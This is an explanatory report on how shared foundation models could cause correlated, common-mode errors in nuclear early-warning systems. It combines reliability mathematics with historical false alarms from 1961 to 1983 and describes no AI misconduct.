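# Common-mode failure from shared foundation models in nuclear warning, within one state and between rivals

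## What the concern is and how nuclear warning works

Nuclear early-warning systems detect missile launches and help a state's leaders judge whether an attack is under way. A false alarm or a missed attack could be catastrophic, so designers build in redundancy. Several sensors, command centres and people assess the same event, so a single error should not determine the leaders' judgment. Common-mode failure defeats this protection because components meant to back one another up fail at once and in the same way, from a shared cause.

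Armed forces are building many intelligence, planning and command tools on a small number of large AI models. If those models share a weakness, tools that look separate could all be wrong about the same event. Rival nuclear states whose models have a common origin could make the same mistake at the same time. Nobody has published a test of this on a real nuclear warning system. The American system is the best documented, and its design shows which safeguards a shared weakness could undermine.

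### From a launch to the President

The United States calls its system Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment. The official public account, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, divides the work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications, the whole apparatus through which a president learns of an attack and sends orders.)

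Surveillance starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust. The main ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects them to give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack. A control station in Colorado turns their data into event reports. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota can then confirm the launch once the missile has climbed above their horizon. The United States has retired its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays says leaves the country more exposed to missiles from the south.

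A sensor registers heat or radar echoes against a background that includes aurora, solar glare and known satellites, and a person or machine has to decide which patterns are missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. (Hayes, of the Nautilus Institute, is a different author from Hays.) The instruction separates three tasks: detecting an event, discriminating between threatening and harmless events, and notifying the command centres. Each task involves a trade-off between doing it well and producing false reports. Operators can adjust the trade-off, but according to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

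In the correlation step, staff and computers combine the sensor data with intelligence about potentially hostile events. In the warning step, they check whether the reports are valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites. A commander then makes the assessment. For North America, the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, weighs the sensor data and makes a personal judgement of whether to believe it. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the result in an emergency conference call.

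Hays describes a series of conference calls that escalate with the apparent threat. The first calls assess the warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the signs of an attack grow stronger, and the last calls oversee the sending of orders. Most events don't get far beyond the first calls. Hayes cites a 1985 thesis reporting that there were four times as many conferences to evaluate possible threats in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s, but that only six events in the early 1980s reached the more serious threat assessment conference.

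All of this and the President's decision must fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, by Hays's figures, and into a few minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. That leaves very little time for anyone to check the summary against the raw data.

### Two kinds of physics

The main safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar, should confirm an attack. The Department of Defense's wording is "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Sunlight reflecting off high cloud might register on an infrared sensor as a rocket plume, but it will not produce the radar track of an incoming warhead. Two infrared satellites observing the same plume from different angles can locate the missile better, but they do not satisfy the rule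 because both depend on heat.

The dual phenomenology rule is less clearly binding than its reputation suggests, and looks more like a strong working practice than an absolute requirement. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In the official text, two sources only "help clarify the operational situation". Hays allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the President. Coverage also has gaps. Under the instruction that Hayes analyses, infrared and radar coverage are graded separately, and a system is rated green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, so up to a quarter of that area can lie outside its view.

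Checking infrared data against radar data is valuable because the two sensors can fail independently. If their errors are unrelated, both will rarely be wrong at the same time, and any shared source of error reduces that advantage. Using different physics makes only the sensors independent. Data from both still passes through software, a correlation centre, displays and written summaries. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, agreement between them may reflect a tendency of the model, and the officer looking at the screen has no easy way to tell.

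The concern also applies to China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese experts want to fuse data from different types of sensors and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. The paper argues that both attitudes undermine any dual phenomenology practice China might adopt.

### One model behind many tools

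A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term. A company or laboratory, called the provider, first trains a neural network at great expense on huge quantities of text, images and computer code. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Customers then adapt the model cheaply by training it a little further on their own documents, giving it written instructions, or connecting it to their databases and software. All products built on the same model share the expensive initial training.

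During a crisis, an intelligence staff might use one AI tool to label vehicles in satellite photographs of a missile base, another to translate intercepted messages, and a third to condense the day's reports into a page for the watch officer. Programmers might use an assistant to write the code that filters incoming data, and planners might use another tool to lay out possible responses. Although these products have different names, interfaces and contractors, they may all run on one foundation model or on close relatives of it. If that model tends to mistake a dispersal exercise for launch preparations, the photograph labels, the translation and the summary could all be biased toward that reading, and the officer would count them as three independent pieces of evidence.

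A shared language model could cause common-mode failure in nuclear warning without being connected to a satellite. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile warning software as rule-based, meaning that it follows fixed instructions, and the AI in nuclear command generally as narrow and task-specific. But intelligence enters the warning chain at the correlation step and, according to the official account, can also corroborate sensor data at the warning step. A shared model that shapes the intelligence can therefore influence how people interpret a sensor report it never processed. A programming assistant could also leave similar faults in the satellite software and the radar software, and those faults would remain after the assistant was switched off.

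The boundary may also move. Saltini and colleagues infer from official statements that AI's main roles in nuclear command will be strategic warning and decision support, including combining data from several sensors. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. Strategic Command promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Keeping a human in the loop offers some protection against common-mode failure, provided that person has at least one source of information that the shared model has not processed.

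### Three ways for a system to fail

Engineers separate common-mode failure from two neighbours, and real examples from the warning system make the difference plain.

A single point of failure is a component with no backup whose loss alone stops the function that depends on it. Strategic Command's former headquarters needed all three of its chillers to cool its computers. The commander told the Senate that if any chiller stopped, staff had to start shutting computers down.

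In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Hayes worries that an error in regional warning could spread to the national system that serves the President. Regional commands face short missile flight times, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed.

In a common-mode failure, a shared cause affects each component directly, so no component has to pass the error to another. Regional and national warning systems use the same infrared satellites and ground stations, and Hayes points out that a fault in these could affect both systems at once.

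Common-mode failure occurs when two AI tools, working separately, misjudge the same event because they inherited the same weakness. AI tools can also fail through a single point of failure, as when several depend on a provider's server and it goes down, or through a cascade, as when one tool writes a wrong summary and a second plans from it. Common-mode failure is the hardest of the three to notice, because an outage is obvious, whereas two tools that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other. Adding another copy of the same model does not help. The usual remedy is diversity, meaning differences in design, data, method or physics that make backups less likely to fail together.

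### Where the idea came from

The general argument began outside the nuclear field. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a mathematical model of employers ranking job applicants. They showed that the overall quality of hiring can fall when all employers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's previous method. Earlier concerns about monoculture had focused on unexpected shocks that hit every user at once. This decline in hiring quality can occur without such a shock, but only under certain conditions.

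Bommasani and co-authors extended this concern to foundation models in the same year, under the name homogenization. When many applications are built on one model, they can all inherit its defects. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether shared algorithms cause the same people to lose out everywhere. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) then discussed correlated failure as a safety problem for systems of many AI agents.

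*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a monoculture can be at least as accurate as a varied set of algorithms. For example, everyone could share an ensemble, a single tool that pools the estimates of many algorithms. In the paper's hiring comparisons, the shared ensemble did best, varied algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. This is a good argument against treating every shared tool as a danger. It is less reassuring about foundation models, because the ensemble did best by drawing on more independent estimates, and pooling five products built on one model would not provide five independent estimates.

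Applied to nuclear warning, the concern breaks into five claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Many military tools rest on few models. Contracts and official statements can confirm or refute this.
2. Related models err together, giving wrong answers on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. Researchers can measure this wherever they know the right answers.
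3. Safe warning depends on independent errors. Reliability theory and the record of past false alarms bear on this one.
4. Rival states' models are related, whether through common training data, openly released weights or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
5. Errors on both sides at once are worse than separate ones. If one state has a false alarm, its rival's calm behaviour is evidence against it. If both are alarmed, each can take the other's reaction as proof.

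The concern within one state depends on the first three claims, and the concern between rivals depends on all five. Neither concern would hold if related models turned out not to err together, but the concern within one state would still hold if rival states used unrelated models. The last claim is the hardest to test because the evidence has to come from simulated crises and from reasoning about how leaders behave.

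### Why there is no direct evidence

Secrecy prevents outsiders from calculating how often two warning channels are wrong together. Hays notes that the directives governing the certification of US nuclear command systems are classified. The released instruction on missile warning mentions ten measures of effectiveness, but all ten are redacted. There are no current public figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day, so outsiders cannot calculate even the ordinary false-alarm rate.

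The published testing rules have no measure of an AI algorithm's reliability comparable to their standards for radio links. A 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapons and the procedures for commanding them, examined in Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), counts 99 percent connectivity on some radio links as fully satisfactory and anything under 96 percent as unacceptable. The newer methods for assessing an AI algorithm's reliability remain opaque. Even insiders have found the reliability of older systems hard to explain. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, and that he could not effectively explain why.

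Declassification would solve only part of the problem. No state has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so no warning system has a record of real attacks detected or missed. The only available evidence comes from test launches and false alarms, most of which date from before foundation models existed.

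## How shared errors weaken redundant warning

Engineers designing nuclear reactor shutdown systems dealt with common-mode failure decades before AI became a concern. Their methods also apply to warning systems. The methods require only an assumption about how much error the channels share and can be used without a record of real attacks.

### Two channels with a shared cause

Suppose a warning system has two channels, and each raises a false alarm with probability p = 0.001 in a given period. (All the rates in this example are illustrative.) If the channels fail independently, both raise a false alarm in the same period with probability p², or one in a million. If the period is one day, each channel raises a false alarm about once every three years, and both do so on the same day about once every 2,700 years.

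The beta-factor model is the simplest way to drop the assumption of independence. It splits each channel's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike both channels at once, and the remaining 1 − β arises separately in each. The probability that both fail together is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that both channels fail from a shared cause, and the second is the probability that they fail separately by coincidence. With β = 0.1 the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the figure for fully independent channels, even though nine in ten of each channel's failures are independent of the other channel. The model is crude, but a risk assessment handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still lists it alongside more elaborate models.

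The first term now accounts for almost all of the risk, so the usual ways of improving a warning system help less than designers might expect. With β fixed at 0.1, making each channel ten times more reliable cuts joint false alarms only tenfold, instead of the hundredfold it would achieve if the channels were independent. Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause sets off all three.

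### What a second alarm is worth

An officer who sees an alarm on one channel checks the other to decide whether to believe it. Bayes' rule gives the value of that check. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of an alarm during an attack and divided by its probability when there is no attack.

If each channel detects a real attack with probability 0.99, independently of the other, the first alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. If false alarms are independent too, an alarm on the second channel multiplies the odds by another 990. With β = 0.1, however, a false alarm on the first channel comes with a false alarm on the second about one time in ten, so the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.1, or about 10.

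Suppose the chance of an attack in the period was one in a million before any alarm. After two alarms, an officer who believed the channels were independent would put the chance at about 50 percent, when the correct figure is about 1 percent.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Probability that both channels give a false alarm | Average wait, if a period is a day | Second alarm multiplies the odds of attack by |
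|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 990 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 1,400 years | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 250 years | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 27 years | 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years | 1 |

Even a β of 0.001 doubles the rate of joint false alarms, so it is not safe to describe two channels this reliable as "mostly independent". At the other extreme, where the second channel only copies the first, its alarm adds no evidence and should not change the officer's opinion.

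The same arithmetic can also favour shared models. Joint false alarms depend mainly on the product βp, so a shared model that raises β can still be worth having if it lowers p enough. Suppose two older tools each have p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, and a new shared model lowers p to 0.0001 but raises β to 0.1. The rate of joint false alarms stays at about one in 100,000, and each channel alone produces a tenth as many false alarms as before, so the new system is no worse by these measures. But its users might see the improved accuracy of each channel, multiply as though the channels were independent, and arrive at one in 100 million, underestimating the joint rate by a factor of a thousand.

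### Requiring both channels or accepting either

The dual phenomenology rule requires both channels to report an alarm before it counts as confirmed. Reactor protection often requires only one channel to act. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) takes as its standard case a system in which either of two channels can shut the reactor down, whatever the other does. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive, but failing to shut down in an emergency could be a disaster.

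The rule for combining the channels determines which shared errors are dangerous. If the system requires both channels to report an attack, a false alarm gets through only when both produce it, so the dangerous shared errors are false alarms. This rule also raises the rate of missed attacks from one in 100 for a single channel to about two in 100 for the pair, because the pair fails to confirm an attack if either channel misses it.

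If the system reports an attack when either channel signals one, false alarms roughly double, to two in 1,000 periods. An attack then goes unreported only when both channels miss it, so the danger lies in shared misses. Both channels miss one attack in 10,000 if their misses are independent. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the figure rises to about 11 in 10,000.

A real warning system can use both rules at different steps. Hays thinks it possible that infrared data alone would be enough to wake the President. If so, an either-channel rule governs that step, even if officials would want radar confirmation before recommending a launch. A shared AI model could do harm at both steps, causing shared false alarms if it tends to classify ambiguous activity as an attack, and shared misses if it tends to classify unfamiliar activity as harmless. Each tendency has its own value of β,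 and measuring one value gives no information about the other.

### Why separately built tools still fail together

The beta-factor model assumes a shared cause of failure. In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped to remove such causes and get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program without contact, then comparing the outputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate development is not enough. They imagined all the versions of a program that developers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. In effect θ(x) measures how difficult the input is. The argument then takes three steps:

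1. For one particular input x, two versions chosen independently both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall probability of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Joint failure therefore has probability (Eθ)² + Var θ, where E means the average and Var the variance.

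The term (Eθ)² is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that arises is equally difficult. Uneven difficulty alone therefore makes the versions fail together more often than independence would predict. When one version fails, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that 27 separately written programs did not fail independently.

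For false alarms, the inputs are harmless events that a warning system has to dismiss. Suppose 99 percent of them are easy and no version ever misjudges them. The other 1 percent are hard, perhaps because sunlight strikes a cloud at an odd angle, and each version misjudges them with probability 0.1. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as in the two-channel example. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together in one case in a million. They actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or in one case in ten thousand, so they behave like channels with β = 0.1 even though they share no components and no developer copied another.

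For AI, the favourable case would be versions that different laboratories trained without sharing anything. Two tools built on one foundation model do not fail independently, even on a single input, because a flaw in the original model can affect both. If the tools were identical, both would fail whenever either did, in one case in 1,000. Tools adapted from the same model in different ways should usually fail together at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, but the theory does not give an exact rate.

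Adding more versions and taking a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where a single version fails on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs. They assumed a spread of difficulty across inputs that they thought plausible but had no data to confirm. With that spread, it takes seventeen versions to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

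Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. If more than half of all possible versions fail on some kind of input, a larger panel is more likely to get that input wrong than a smaller one. When each version has a 60 percent chance of error, the majority in a panel of five is wrong 68 percent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. If AI models had all learned from similar accounts of past crises, most of them might misread an unfamiliar kind of missile test, and adding more such models to the vote would then make a wrong result more likely.

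### How different methods can do better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, relaxed that assumption. They considered two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. A version made by each method then fails on the same input with probability

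E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. A and B then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the running example, suppose each method fails only on the 1 percent of inputs that are hard for it, and with probability 0.1 on those. If the two sets of hard inputs are the same, the probability of joint failure is one in 10,000, as before. If half of each set overlaps, it is one in 20,000. If the sets do not overlap at all, the two versions never fail together. For joint failure to be as rare as it would be under independence, one in a million, no more than one in a hundred of A's hard inputs can also be hard for B. A moderate difference in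 method therefore reduces joint failure only modestly, and large reductions require almost no overlap.

Dual phenomenology relies on the difference between infrared and radar. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors does not guarantee that the programs processing their data have independent design faults, and anyone who claims they do needs evidence.

Using different methods is also not enough by itself. If method B is worse, and fails on 20 percent of the inputs that are hard for A, pairing A with B gives twice as many joint failures as pairing two versions made with A. Littlewood and colleagues note that in systems that vote among three versions, mixing methods can give a worse result than using one method throughout, even when the methods have equal average reliability. A defence ministry that bought a weak second model for the sake of variety could end up with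 less protection than before.

Littlewood and colleagues suspected in 2001 that the possibility of versions failing together less often than independence predicts might prove a mathematical curiosity. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between versions and cannot assume there is none.

### How many sources five reports amount to

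Intelligence staff often combine several estimates instead of waiting for two yes-or-no alarms. Here the useful quantity is the effective number of sources, meaning the number of independent sources that would give an equally precise average. For N sources whose errors have correlation ρ with one another, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from a classical result, restated by Chen (2026) in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that the variance of the average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times the variance of one source. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, five reports are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. No number of reports can be worth more than 1/ρ, which here is two.

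The result holds if every source has the same error variance, every pair has the same correlation, and the analyst weights the sources equally. It also leaves out constant bias. If five tools always overstate the chance of attack by 20 percentage points, that error does not appear in ρ, and averaging does not remove it.

The effective number of sources is a poor guide to how often rare false alarms coincide. In the two-channel example with β = 0.1, the correlation between the channels' false alarms is also about 0.1, and the formula gives 1.8 effective sources instead of two. Yet joint false alarms are a hundred times more common than they would be if the channels were independent. A correlation that would hardly matter when averaging estimates can remove most of the protection against a joint false alarm.

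### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

Individual error rates and pairwise correlations determine how often two channels are both wrong, but not how often three or more are all wrong. Chen proves this with three models that are each wrong half the time. Any two are wrong together in a quarter of cases, so every pair is independent, with a correlation of zero. The table shows two arrangements from Chen's proof, with a row for full independence between them for comparison. In each row, the three models have equal shares of the errors.

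| Arrangement | None wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never all wrong | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Fully independent | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Often all wrong | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Testing the models two at a time would give identical results in all three rows. But the rate at which all three fail together is zero in the first row, one in eight in the second and one in four in the third. If a watch officer planned to act only when all three agreed, pairwise tests could not show whether they would never fail together or would do so a quarter of the time.

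The gap matters most when all the models misread the same class of event. Chen represents this with a common shock, in which an event defeats every model at once with probability π. On every other event, each model errs independently with probability a. The chance that m models all fail is then π + (1 − π)aᵐ. With π = 0.01 and a = 0.1, two models both fail on about 2 percent of events, five all fail on about 1 percent, and fifty still all fail on about 1 percent. Pairwise correlations do not reveal this floor, and Chen found this to be a practical problem with current language models. The remedy is to count how often all the models are wrong together.

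### The missing value of β

None of this gives the actual value of β for a pair of warning channels. Reactor analysts estimate β from long records of pump, valve and generator failures. Nobody outside government has a comparable record for warning channels, and even a complete one would be short, because joint failures should be rare.

Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is hard to estimate for a similar reason. It would require running many independently developed versions on the same input, which Littlewood and colleagues thought impractical for ordinary software projects. AI has made the task easier in one respect, because dozens of models already exist and researchers can cheaply put the same question to all of them. But they still need to know the right answer, and they need questions that resemble the events a warning system would face.

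Testing a particular system directly takes many cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that helps shut down Britain's Sizewell B reactor. By the same arithmetic, showing with the same confidence that two warning channels share a false alarm no more than once in a million periods would take about 4.6 million periods without one. With one-day periods that would take more than 12,000 years, so the test would have to use recorded or simulated events.

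Simulated events are useful only if hard cases are as common in the test as in service, and a crisis changes how common they are. Forces disperse, exercises multiply and an adversary may jam sensors or plant misleading signals. Suppose the share of hard events in the running example rises from 1 percent to 10 percent during a crisis. Joint false alarms then rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, although neither channel has changed. A β or a false-alarm rate measured in peacetime might therefore be accurate and still lead people to underestimate the risk of joint false alarms in a crisis.

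Testing can also change the quantity it is meant to measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose developers debug two tools with the same test cases and happen to remove only faults that the tools did not share. If this eliminates half of each tool's failures, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and β doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Each tool then looks twice as reliable on its own, but the rate at which both raise a false alarm stays at about one in 10,000.

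## Past warning failures that had a single shared cause

Warning channels have failed together before. Four American incidents between 1961 and 1980 are known well enough to show what the channels had in common and how people discovered the mistake. A Soviet false alarm in 1983, in which only one kind of sensor failed, makes a useful comparison.

### Separate lines through one relay station

On 24 November 1961 the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and long-range missiles, lost contact with NORAD and with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. SAC had several lines, including commercial telephone circuits, and believed they followed separate routes. By the usual account, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines and wait. Staff then radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, and its crew confirmed that nobody had attacked the base. The lines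 all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had cut them off.

The relay station was a single point of failure, which a full map of the lines would have shown. SAC's officers thought they had backups, so a simultaneous breakdown seemed very unlikely to be an accident, and an equipment fault looked like evidence of war.

### A solar storm and three radars

By 1967 the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System had three radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire. They were so far apart that a fault or storm at one would not affect the others. But all three used the same radio frequency, 440 megahertz, and on the afternoon of 23 May, American time, the Sun was above the horizon at all of them.

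In May 1967, a solar flare produced a burst of radio noise that was the strongest yet recorded at one frequency. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) describes how the noise interfered with warning radars and how the military mistook it for jamming. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of these radars as a potential act of war. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, at least a few bomber crews ran to their planes, and in a real attack they would have had less than 15 minutes to take off.

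A small group of Air Force solar forecasters inside NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex exposed the error by persuading senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause. They received reports from observatories that watched the Sun directly, so their information did not depend on the radars. Their forecast centre had opened less than two years earlier.

The same solar activity disrupted the long-range radio that SAC used to talk to its aircraft. If the bombers had taken off, Knipp and colleagues argue, SAC might have found it difficult or impossible to recall them. The solar activity therefore affected both the warning system and the radio needed to correct a mistaken response, a danger that a list of redundant radars would not have revealed.

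The evidence for the 1967 incident is weaker than for the later ones. Air Force documents from the early 1980s mention "drastic impacts" on the warning systems but do not describe them. The account of the jamming and the bombers relies partly on the memories of people who were there, some of them co-authors of the paper, and on memorial tributes to the officer in charge of the forecasters. The physical cause is not in doubt, though. It acted again in July 2002, when a NORAD radar site reported several nonexistent incoming objects during a solar flare.

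### A simulated attack on live screens

In 1979 four command posts received missile warnings: NORAD's in Colorado, SAC's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate in Maryland. Each had its own staff and displays. In the early hours of 9 November, alarms went off at several defence sites, and analysts at NORAD saw hundreds of Soviet missiles on their monitors (UPI 2019). SAC and the Pentagon saw the same apparent attack at the same moment because their screens showed the output of the same NORAD computers. In the beta-factor model, the screens had a β close to 1, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the attack was real.

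The false missile warning came from a software test. The test was meant to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *721st msg*, a page on a unit at Cheyenne Mountain. The simulation somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records with commentary, calls that story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. After reading the Pentagon's explanation, David Aaron, the President's deputy national security adviser, complained that it was "not possible to figure out what happened", according to *National Security Policy*, a State Department volume of official records.

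Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war, without the President on board. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning Carter when an assistant called to say other warning systems showed no launches.

Those other systems exposed the error because some of their data did not pass through NORAD. Senators Hart and Goldwater report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which looked for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts. Every other sensor, including the northern radars that tracked intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD, which passed on its results. SAC and the Pentagon could therefore check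 NORAD's results against the satellite data, but they had no independent access to data from the northern radars.

The partial check was enough to expose the false warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's screen. Brown wrote that officers had established in under six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

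Test data got into the live system again the following March, twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Pentagon memoranda, describes both. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as real. For the second test, staff had given all participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and opened a voice link between the sites. The test data still got through, but everyone recognised it immediately.

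The lasting remedy was a physically separate test centre, which NORAD built outside the mountain. It cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. NORAD had asked for a separate testing computer before the 1979 alarm but did not get the money.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

The 1980 failure arose in the messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the device that assembled them began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

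Brown described the false alarms to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the Maryland post's showed 9,000. On 3 June SAC's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles twelve minutes after SAC's first false reading. NORAD's screen stayed clear throughout because its data travelled by a different route. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working. The fault was in the last step, which all the posts except NORAD shared.

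Because their screen was clear, NORAD's officers could tell the others that there was no attack. But they couldn't see the fault, because they had no way to see what their equipment was sending out. The day after the alarm, Carter asked whether the computer systems involved were connected. Brzezinski answered in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that they were, but that the connection had apparently not made them behave alike. Nobody yet knew what had caused the false display.

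Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, from three clues:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Only the first clue would reliably expose a shared error in AI tools. The second and third arose because the chip inserted its twos at random. In 1979 the false data came from a simulation built to resemble an attack, and SAC and the Pentagon received the same picture. Officers who had only compared screens would have become more confident in it. An error inherited from a foundation model would probably resemble the 1979 case.

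Engineers installed a program to catch the error, and NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as before to find the source. On 6 June the fault returned, the program did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had still not fixed the fault, so it bypassed it by switching to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The backup lacked some displays for assessing an attack in detail. It also sent the same information to every command post, including NORAD, so an error in the backup could have appeared on NORAD's screen, the only one that had stayed clear.

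Later changes dealt with the shared path more directly. NORAD put its line checks into a format that could not be mistaken for an attack warning and added a display showing what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. According to the National Security Archive, a July report told Carter that engineers had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again.

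### A false alarm in only one kind of sensor

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet ground radars detected no missiles. The accepted explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the satellite's infrared sensors.

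Unlike the radars in 1967, the Soviet satellites and radars had no shared vulnerability to the Sun. Dual phenomenology is meant for this situation. It was of limited help to Petrov, because missiles launched from the United States would have taken several more minutes to come into the radars' view, and he had to report before then. An independent channel is useful only if its information arrives before the decision. In those first minutes, Petrov could check the satellite warning only against his own idea of what an attack would look like.

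### Can backups cause failures?

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied incidents like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan argued that adding backups can make this worse. Each backup adds parts and connections, which give faults more ways to interact. Backups can also hide a broken part from operators by keeping the system working. Managers who trust the backups may take risks they would otherwise avoid. The backups may also share a weakness with what they back up.

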